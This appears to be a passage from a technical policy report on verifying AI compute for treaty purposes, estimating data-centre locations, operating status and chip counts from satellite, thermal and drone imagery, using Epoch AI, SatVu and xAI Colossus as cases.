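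true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, but the classifier is still useful because it cuts a million buildings to about 10,000 while missing only five of the hidden sites. At ten minutes per building, one analyst could review all the alarms in about a year. But sending inspectors to 10,000 addresses to find 95 data centres would be infeasible.

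A second test helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each test changes the odds that a flagged building is a hidden site as follows:

odds after the test = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

With these numbers, each positive result multiplies the odds by 95. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000, rise to roughly 1 to 105 after one positive result, and are close to even after two.

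| Stage | Hidden sites remaining | Other buildings remaining | Share that are hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one test | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After two independent tests | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| After two tests with some shared errors | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |

The last row assumes that a tenth of the first test's false alarms will always be false alarms in the second test too. For example, both a classifier and a person looking at a sharper image might mistake a refrigerated warehouse for a data centre because of the rows of cooling units on its roof. Even this modest overlap leaves more than ten times as many false alarms as there would be if the two tests' errors were independent.

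A good second test therefore uses a different kind of evidence, such as electricity records. A refrigerated warehouse or hospital may look like a data centre from above but draw far less than 10 MW. The errors of the two tests still aren't fully independent, because a chemical plant can have both heavy cooling and a constant load. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that thermal imagery might reveal the heat of data halls, chillers and substations, although factories give off heat too.

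Each extra test a building must pass also rules out more real sites. Two tests find 90 of the 100 hidden sites, and adding a third test of the same quality would reduce that to about 86.

Tips and permits also improve the ratio of true to false alarms, by shortening the list of buildings to classify. Suppose they narrow the list to 10,000 buildings, including 50 of the 100 hidden sites. A single test then gives about 48 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly a third of the alarms are real. However, the verifier has not checked the other 50 sites.

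The arithmetic also leaves out legitimate data centres, which make up nearly all of the data centres that a classifier of this kind would find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The classifier would flag most of these, including many that hold few AI chips. Known and declared sites will outnumber hidden ones in the results until the verifier removes them.

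### Known sites and unknown ones

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" and works much better for following construction at a known location. Recent high-resolution images are expensive and harder to obtain than archived ones, a finished building changes little, and even a very large data hall may look too generic to identify without other information. This is the judgement of an experienced imagery analyst, but the Federation did not test it with a search. Both sites in its case studies, Ajman and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, were well known from the start.

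Epoch AI's results look at first like evidence against that view. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the share had reached 44% by September 2026 and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. A small research group reached that share in about a year, using mostly public sources.

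But Epoch AI rarely searched without leads. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch AI's researchers using building permits and other local legal documents as well as satellite images. The sites had permits on file, and in many cases the owner had announced them. The neighbouring sites in Ohio come closest to a discovery from imagery alone, but Epoch AI was already searching a business park where it expected to find a data centre. Its record is good evidence that imagery can pinpoint a site once someone knows the rough location, but gives little indication of how many sites a search without leads would find.

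Capacity that Epoch AI has not located is not necessarily hidden, because the group prioritises large sites, mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and began with the United States. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would be about 10 MW.

Its Chinese entries are more relevant to a verifier working without an owner's help. The Zhangbei estimate of 169 MW of IT power uses satellite imagery and Epoch AI's models of cooling and chip efficiency, but no permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses company disclosures and gives an estimate of 170 MW. These entries show that an analyst can assess a large campus without public permits. However, both campuses have well-known operators and are more than 15 times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to miss data centres. Even then, it can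 be unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia and names ByteDance only as the possible owner.

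## Telling whether a site is finished and running

A search like the one in Madison County finds a building that is probably a data centre but may still be empty. Operators put up the walls and roof first, then install power equipment, cooling and servers. They may then wait for chips or a grid connection. An analyst who assumes every roofed building is full will therefore overestimate the number of chips.

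Counting buildings as running too early can cause a large error. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed 509,000 H100e at the Texas site and described buildings 5 to 8 as roofed, with work continuing inside. If the listed chips are all in the first four buildings and the other four will hold as many, counting the new buildings too early would add about 500,000 H100e, half of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for worldwide. Epoch AI is more cautious with sites at an earlier stage. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists 0 MW because June 2026 images showed no completed roofs or active cooling, and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* lists 0 MW for a site with two half-roofed buildings.

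A verifier needs to distinguish between an empty shell, an equipped but idle hall, and a running hall. Optical images, which record reflected sunlight, are often enough to identify an empty shell. Telling an idle hall from a running one usually requires a thermal image, which records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off.

| State | Optical image | Thermal image |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Roof and walls, few or no cooling units, unfinished substation | Building warms and cools with the weather |
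| Fitted-out hall | Rows of cooling units, generators, complete substation | Cooling units about as cold as their surroundings |
| Running hall | Same as a fitted-out hall | Cooling units and transformers warmer than their surroundings, even at night |

Amazon's standard buildings, with no obvious fans outside, are again an exception.

### Following construction in optical images

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. During commissioning, the operator tests the equipment and switches it on. This happens mostly indoors, so the only visible sign may be more cars. An analyst can tell from the cars that staff are there, but not what they are doing.

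Cleared land usually leads to a building. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that, of the 136 gigawatts of projects where the company has detected land clearing, only one project, a solar farm, has been cancelled. But SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, and many of the projects could still fail. The paper also finds that the wait between clearing and the first structure varies enormously, so cleared land is a poor guide to when a site will open.

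Images of the Ajman data centre show why a verifier shouldn't rely on the developer's account of progress. Khazna, the developer, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end.

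Later images remove most of the doubt left by the 18 days between that image and the announcement. In late May and early June, workers were still laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer. The steel frame did not appear nearly complete until an image from 22 August, four months after the announcement. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

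Khazna's opening date was also too optimistic. In October 2024 it said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. A verifier who believed the original date would have counted a 100 MW data centre as running while builders were still working on the frame and roof. Optical images are good for catching this kind of mistake, because a hall without a roof is almost certainly not running.

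### What a thermal sensor measures

All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At these wavelengths, a surface at 27°C gives off roughly 4% more radiation for each degree it warms. The sensor can therefore detect a warm fan housing or transformer, but not the chips, which are under a roof.

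Sunlight complicates daytime thermal images because it heats roofs and partly reflects into the sensor. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record lists HotSat-2 as crossing the equator northbound at noon local time. The satellite crosses southbound around midnight, and images from the night half of its orbit should be easier to interpret.

HotSat-2's best resolution is 3.5 metres, so each pixel covers about 12 square metres and a 2,000-square-metre building would fill about 160 pixels. That is enough to distinguish one data hall from the next, or a substation from a group of chillers. But a large air-cooled chiller is shaped like a shipping container and may be only 2.5 metres wide, which is narrower than a pixel. An analyst could see that part of a row of chillers was warm, but not which chillers were running.

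It is much harder to work out how many megawatts a site is using. Air carries away most of the heat from an air-cooled chiller:

heat removed per second = mass of air moved per second × heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature

A chiller that looks slightly warm in a thermal image could be removing a little heat or a lot, because the image doesn't show how fast its fans are running. If the fans move twice as much air, they can remove the same heat with half the temperature rise. Heat output is even harder to estimate for cooling towers, because much of their heat leaves through evaporation.

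Cooling equipment emits only a tiny fraction of a site's heat as radiation. If a 10 MW site has 500 square metres of exposed cooling equipment, all 10°C warmer than its surroundings, those surfaces emit only about 30 kilowatts of extra radiation, or 0.3% of the site's heat. Wind, rain or a different chiller design could change this signal a great deal even if the computers' power use stayed the same. An analyst would need images of similar equipment at known loads to convert temperature into megawatts. Counting the cooling units gives a better idea of how much power the site could use.

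Teague and colleagues note that HotSat-2 also lacks the paired channels that other instruments use to measure absolute sea temperature. SatVu describes its standard image product as suited to visual interpretation and to finding strong heat signals within a single image. The most reliable comparison is therefore between a site's cooling units and other nearby surfaces in the same image.

### SatVu's evidence

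SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. Its example is an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026) reports that, according to SatVu, heat is visible at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site are active or dormant.

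The image was at least two years old when SatVu released it in January 2026. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says that it came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit at the time of the release. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite worked only from June to December 2023. Detecting a site starting up takes a series of images, because a single image can show only the pattern of heat at one moment.

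SatVu also says its monitoring works around the clock "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks mid-wave infrared, and a single satellite cannot watch a site continuously. The company's figure of up to 20 visits a day is for a future constellation.

SatVu's ability to collect new images has improved since then. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented HotSat-2's first images, which showed three energy sites. One was a Cuban refinery, photographed two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This somewhat supports the idea of detecting a start-up early, but refineries have much hotter equipment than data centres. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that a third satellite has also returned images.

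Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of HotSat images with a data centre's electricity records. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Until someone makes that comparison, we won't know how often analysts using these images would mistake an idle hall for a running one, or the reverse.

### Drones over data centres

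Low-flying aircraft and drones can take far more detailed thermal images than satellites, and they can shoot from an angle to show the sides of equipment as well as the top. But they need access to the airspace, which a government can refuse.

SynMax flew a thermal drone over a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, on 9 March 2026. Industry reports described the first two buildings, each rated at 50 MW, as operational. The first looked finished, but the cooling units across its roof were uniformly cold. The second was still a steel frame with some wall panels. An optical image would have disproved the reports about the second building, but not those about the first.

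At Abilene, SynMax found heat across all the cooling equipment of the first two buildings and concluded that they were running. The operator agreed and gave 30 September 2025 as the opening date, but an industry database listed a date two months earlier.

These cases support the basic method but don't measure its accuracy. SynMax sells the flights, and it already suspected that Vineland was late. A cold roof on one day also doesn't rule out brief tests on other days, or a few servers running at too low a load to noticeably warm the equipment.

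### Counting turbines at Colossus

Some data centres generate their own electricity, and a verifier can look for the generating equipment, which runs hotter than a chiller. xAI began installing gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that later brought legal action over xAI's turbines, obtained aerial photographs of the site with help from SouthWings, which arranges flights. The center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) reported 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW.

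The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI had been offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024. But according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the county health department had no permits on file in August 2024, xAI applied for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county approved them on 2 July. If that is right, xAI had no permission for any of its 35 turbines in April 2025, and 15 was the number it had applied for.

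The photographs didn't show how many turbines were running. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were. The Southern Environmental Law Center then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera and found more than 30 running. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, so it is much easier to tell whether a turbine is running than whether a chiller is slightly warm.

Counting turbines can still give a misleading estimate of power. NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) says that satellite images from later that spring showed xAI had removed some smaller turbines but added three larger ones.

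A flight also records only one moment. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone footage from January 2026 of the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. Of the plant's 27 turbines, 15 were running. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 since November, so at least three of those 18 were off during the flight.

### Detecting exhaust from orbit

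A satellite can also detect the turbines' pollution. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. Its pixels are about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, far too large to show a turbine. They rotated each image so that the wind always pointed the same way, then averaged two weeks of images at a time so that a faint plume would stand out from the background.

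The researchers tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they scaled up their results for Southaven. They first detected a plume there in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, give or take 220. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that xAI was running only some of them.

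Because this method has been tested against ground instruments, it is better supported than thermal satellite imaging of data centres. However, it works only for large power plants that pollute heavily. Most of the Southaven turbines lacked equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, and TEMPO would not have detected the plant if it had emitted only the 47 kilograms an hour expected under its permit. The method also can't detect a data centre that draws all its power from the grid, because such a site has no plume of its own. The researchers also needed records from another gas plant 1.5 kilometres away to rule it out as the source.

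### Other sources of steady heat

Even a clear heat signal doesn't show what a site is used for. SatVu's example of an active data centre is a bitcoin mine, and some American mines are as large as 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Factories and refrigerated warehouses also give off steady heat.

Repeated images could help distinguish AI data centres from some other kinds of site. Bitcoin miners often shut down when electricity is expensive, so a site that goes cold whenever prices rise is more likely to be a mine, although AI operators can reduce their load too. A factory may have furnaces, chimneys or deliveries of raw materials that a data centre wouldn't need.

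Ordinary cloud computing is the hardest use to rule out, because its servers need similar cooling and may also run all day. AI halls tend to give off more heat per square metre, but a sparsely filled AI hall could look the same as a busy cloud hall. To tell them apart, the verifier would need evidence of what the operator bought, or an inspection.

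## Estimating how many chips a site holds

Once a verifier has found a running data centre, it needs to estimate how many chips are inside. SemiAnalysis sells access to a model that does this partly from satellite images, and Epoch AI has published its own method openly. An analyst measures the cooling equipment, works out how much heat it can remove, converts that into IT power and divides by the power each chip needs. The last step is often the least certain, because nothing outside the building shows which chips it contains.

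### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, then counts the units, counts the fans on each unit, and measures the fans' diameter. Measuring requires a sharp image. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide, so misjudging its diameter by one pixel changes the calculated area by about 11%. At 50 centimetres, a one-pixel error changes the area by almost 20%.

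Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, to relate each product's appearance to its capacity. The inputs are the type of cooling, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers need separate models, because a tower evaporates water and can remove far more heat with each fan. The output is the capacity per cooling unit, meaning the most heat that one unit can remove, in megawatts. Then:

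IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is the ratio of the site's cooling capacity to its IT power. It is greater than 1 because the cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. A second formula gives the power of the whole facility:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak PUE is a facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power, whereas ordinary PUE is based on the energy used over a period such as a year. The peak figure is usually a little higher because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

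These formulas estimate what a site could use, so a half-empty hall with all of its chillers installed gets the same result as a full one.

### Seven towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document provides a check. It gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers measure cooling towers in tons, a unit of heat removal equal to 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. By industry convention, each ton corresponds to a flow of 3 gallons a minute:

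144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The model's result is within 1% of this figure. However, the permit gives a flow of water, and converting that flow to heat involves assuming that the water cools by about 5.6°C as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by 7°C, the same flow would carry away 25% more heat.

The match also tests only the first half of the calculation. Dividing 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 191 MW, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW for each building. Ordinary overheads are far too small to explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left a lot of room for growth. An analyst who counted the fans correctly but relied on the formula alone would have estimated more than twice the listed IT power.

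### From megawatts to chips

The next formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's published maximum power for one AI chip alone. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. IT overhead is the power of all computing equipment on the site divided by the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14, based on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design.

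Take a site with 100 megawatts of IT power. Nvidia's DGX H100 server contains eight H100s and draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The DGX B200 contains eight B200s, from the newer Blackwell generation, and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists maximum power ratings for the chips alone of 700 watts for the H100 and 1,000 watts for the B200.

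| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 0.70 kW | 1.00 kW |
| Server overhead | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| IT power needed per chip | 1.45 kW | 2.04 kW |
| Chips in 100 MW | 68,800 | 49,100 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.27 |
| H100e in 100 MW | 68,800 | 111,600 |

With B200s, the site would hold 29% fewer chips but have 62% more computing capacity. The 1.45 kilowatts per H100 is higher than Parshall's estimate of 1 kilowatt for real workloads because it is a maximum and includes the site's other computing equipment.

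Two mistakes in reading the data sheets can each double an estimate. The first is mixing speeds that were calculated differently. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the stated speed. Lenovo Press lists the B200 at 9 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity and 4.5 quadrillion without. Dividing the B200's speed with sparsity by the H100's speed without it would double the site's apparent capacity. The second mistake is taking the name GB200 literally. It refers to a module containing two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s.

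Sites may also use chips other than H100s and B200s, and the same power can support more than four times as much computing capacity at one site as at another. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 48,000 H100e per 100 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a new Google site in Fort Wayne with 383,000 H100e on 173 MW, or about 221,000 per 100 MW.

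The low Huawei figure is in line with other evidence. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's GB200 system performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as a system built from Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips, is also about 2.6 times its estimate for Horinger.

Even similar buildings on one campus can differ this much. Epoch AI lists the first three Omaha buildings at 79 MW each. The first, opened in 2024, adds 40,000 H100e, while the third, opened in mid-2026, adds 111,000. A planned fifth building with the same power would add about 400,000.

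To guess the chip type, Epoch AI looks up which chips the site's owner was acquiring and assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. For example, if a Google data centre began running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. For chips other than Nvidia's, it uses the combined server and IT overhead of Nvidia's GB200 system, which is 1.74. Inferring chips from the owner's purchases is reasonable for Google, but much weaker for an undeclared building whose owner is unknown and may have bought several kinds of chip from resellers.

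Estimates of a site's chips can depend heavily on the assumed mix of chips, as a revision to Huawei's site in Wuhu shows. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its estimate of the mix there, while leaving the power almost the same, at 197 MW instead of 199. The estimated capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but the estimated number of chips rose from about 101,000 to 173,000, partly because the new mix included 84,000 of Nvidia's weaker H20s. The revision would have made a verifier more worried about Wuhu if it were enforcing a limit on the number of chips, but less worried if the limit were on computing capacity.

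### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. For other sites, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

The model is probably less accurate at new sites than in these results, because Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model partly on the reference data. A fair test would use sites left out of the tuning, preferably including some whose operators had not published anything.

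Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better margin to plan around. For a site estimated at 100 MW, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. Larger errors are possible, because product specifications show that a unit's real capacity can be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

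The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI calculated a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the upper end is two and a half times the lower end. Even well-known sites still need large corrections, as in late November 2026, when Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW, which added about 360,000 H100e.

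Uncertainty about the type of chip widens the range further. If a site estimated at 100 MW might hold either H100s or B200s, its capacity could be from 49,000 H100e (71 MW of H100s) to 156,000 H100e (140 MW of B200s). Adding up the estimates for all of a country's sites would average out some of this error, but not a bias that the estimates share, such as an overestimate for a common type of chiller.

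### Condensers that looked like cooling towers

The accuracy figures are little help if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausibly high for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils and don't evaporate water.

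The mistake is easy to understand because the Wisconsin fans are slightly larger than the tower fans in Omaha but remove much less heat. PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin* reports that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. In *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI now estimates that the first building has 369 MW of IT power and expects the second to have about the same. That is 2 to 4 MW of IT power per fan, depending on whether the fans serve one building or both, compared with 15 MW of cooling capacity per fan in Omaha.

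At Fairwater's current ratio of chips to power, an analyst who accepted the 1.5 GW figure would have overestimated the first building's capacity by at least a million H100e, which is about the size of the worldwide residual. Epoch AI caught the error because the result was far too large for a building of that size. A similar error that put a 10 MW site at 30 MW might look plausible.

Fairwater's power remained uncertain even after the type of equipment was corrected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still put each building at around a gigawatt, but described this estimate as more speculative than most. Epoch AI bases its current figure on company disclosures, regulatory filings, chip data and satellite images, and does not list its cooling model among the methods.

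Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them and an analyst has to look for other evidence of power demand. Backup generators are one option, but they would give too low a figure at any site where backup capacity is less than peak demand.

An estimate can also be wrong because some of the servers aren't for AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for Meta's Prometheus data centre from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e to correct a mistake that the images had not revealed. An industry expert had told it that one of the tent-like buildings was not for AI and that five conventional data centres on the campus were not the ones Meta had refitted with H100s.

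### Six estimates for Abilene

Other kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI gathered six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and some from its own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

The number of chips is one way to check this. Epoch AI believes the first building holds about 50,000 GB200 chips and uses 103 MW of IT power. That is 2.06 kilowatts per chip, close to the 2.04 calculated above for a B200. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 system imply about 2.5 H100e per chip, so the building has roughly 126,000 H100e, close to the 127,000 that Epoch AI lists. Multiplying 103 MW by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 144 MW.

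The capacity of the substations leads to a similar estimate. Epoch AI describes one of 200 MW and another of 1,000 MW, which together come to 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. This is only a rough check because a substation's capacity limits what a site can draw from the grid, and Abilene also has gas turbines.

The Federation of American Scientists tried a similar comparison at Colossus. The local utility had labelled one substation as 150 MW, and a newer one looked about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement that xAI would receive another 150 MW supported this. The first substation was actually supplying 142 MW, so the method is useful for approximate figures. It would be riskier at a site without a labelled substation for comparison.

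Extra sources help most when their errors are independent, as with the tests used in a search. If each of six independent estimates has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, their average has the same chance of being within a factor of about 1.15. If all six come from the same planning document, averaging them does not improve accuracy.

Two of the statements about Abilene probably share an origin. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six buildings totaling 618 MW had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI notes that this is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Oracle's statement is useful evidence that the buildings were ready, but both companies may have been quoting the same design figure for the buildings' power.

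Even the range from 139 to 190 MW per building leaves an uncertainty of about 400 MW of facility power across eight buildings, enough for roughly 350,000 H100e. A verifier would also have fewer sources for an undeclared site, since its owner would be unlikely to publish an impact report or discuss capacity with investors. The estimate might have to rely on the cooling equipment and a substation alone.

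### Whether images can reveal chips at all

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site holds, what type they are or how much power they use.

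The Federation of American Scientists accepts that optical images cannot show chips or other indoor equipment, but says they are still valuable for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction, and for roughly estimating a data centre's capacity. It also suggests using images taken before the roof goes on, since the foundations may show how many rows of server racks the operator plans to install.

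Heim and Pilz are right about chip type, and the reply contains no real rebuttal on that point. Epoch AI's method works around the problem by taking the type from company statements or ownership data. Heim and Pilz's objection is weaker on power. A power estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to distinguish a 10 MW site from a 100 MW one, and so to decide which building to examine first, but too imprecise to show whether an owner who declared 50,000 chips actually has 60,000.

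A hall's construction date slightly narrows down which chips it might hold. A hall already running in 2023 cannot have opened with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia released later. But its owner could have replaced the servers since then without changing anything outdoors, as long as the new ones fit the existing power and cooling. A purchase record or an employee's account would be much better evidence of the chip type than another satellite image.

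## What imagery misses: small sites, stored chips and deliberate hiding

Epoch AI's database is the best public measure of how much of the world's AI computing capacity outsiders have matched to particular sites. When it launched in November 2025, its 13 sites held about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI estimated to be about 15% of the roughly 15 million that customers had received by then. The share rose to 26% at the end of March 2026 and 46% on 3 December.

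An earlier project, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10 to 20% of existing capacity. The 13 sites covered a similar share because each was very large.

### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

Epoch AI adds up the capacity running at its listed sites and divides by the capacity that chipmakers have sold. Epoch AI gives the numbers behind the March figure:

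5.2 million H100e running ÷ 20.2 million H100e sold = 26%

The sales total stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI assumes that chips take three months to go into service. The share of chips located depends on this total as much as on the sites found. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% share from November to the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of the year, which would mean that Epoch AI had located 3 million, when it had located 2.5 million.

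Both numbers in the division are estimates. For most sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value and 80% of its opening dates to be within six months. The late-November correction to Colossus 2 alone equaled almost two percentage points of the March total. The 90% interval for the December share therefore runs from 30% to 79%, so the part Epoch AI has not located could be from 21% to 70% of the world's capacity.

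Most of that part is probably not hard to find. Coverage tripled in 13 months as Epoch AI's researchers worked through more sites and very large new ones opened. Many of the sites still missing are old, foreign or fairly small, so the researchers have not looked for them. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites listed in September were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's latest estimates for four Chinese sites (Zhangbei, Horinger, Wuhu and Bayin Ulanqab) total about 370,000 H100e, a third of what Chinese companies already held at the end of 2025, even without counting smuggled chips.

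Even large sites can be missing from the list. Epoch AI thinks it has probably missed at least one of the data centres that set a record for computing capacity after August 2024, and that this site may be outside the United States.

The 46% is also not a detection rate. Calculating one would require a list of sites that people had tried to find, including those they missed, and nobody has published such a list.

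### Four sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100e.

| Capacity | Power draw | Usual cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | Large cloud campuses, the biggest bitcoin mines, smelters |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus mines and factories |
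| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings in the United States alone |

A site with 100,000 H100e may draw more power than the table suggests. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW for a cluster of that many H100s, including the servers' other parts and the network switches. Koopmanschap and Barten don't count the similar sites at this size, but there must be fewer than at 10 MW, and an analyst could examine each one.

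That is still possible at 10,000 H100e. The range of 335 to 1,325 data centres is a 70% confidence interval from a 2023 report by Pilz and Heim. Companies have built many more since, but a government could manage even several thousand candidates.

At 1,000 H100e, cooling equipment no longer helps much in identifying a data centre. Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data centre use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers, and at least tens of thousands of American commercial buildings have central chillers too. The number of data centres of this size is also very uncertain. Pilz and Heim didn't count sites above 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only infer that the number lies between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW.

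A cluster of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container. Its outdoor equipment looks the same as the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings, and its electricity use is typical of a medium-sized business with refrigeration. A sharper image or a low-flying drone would not help, because nothing outside is distinctive.

Smaller clusters matter a great deal for unrecorded chips. If a million missing H100e were in clusters of 300, about the size of the larger resale orders in China, there would be more than 3,000 clusters. Each would draw about 0.3 MW, and a satellite search would probably find none of them. Some buyers will have combined several orders in one building, but no public source shows how many have.

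### Why the break falls near 10 MW

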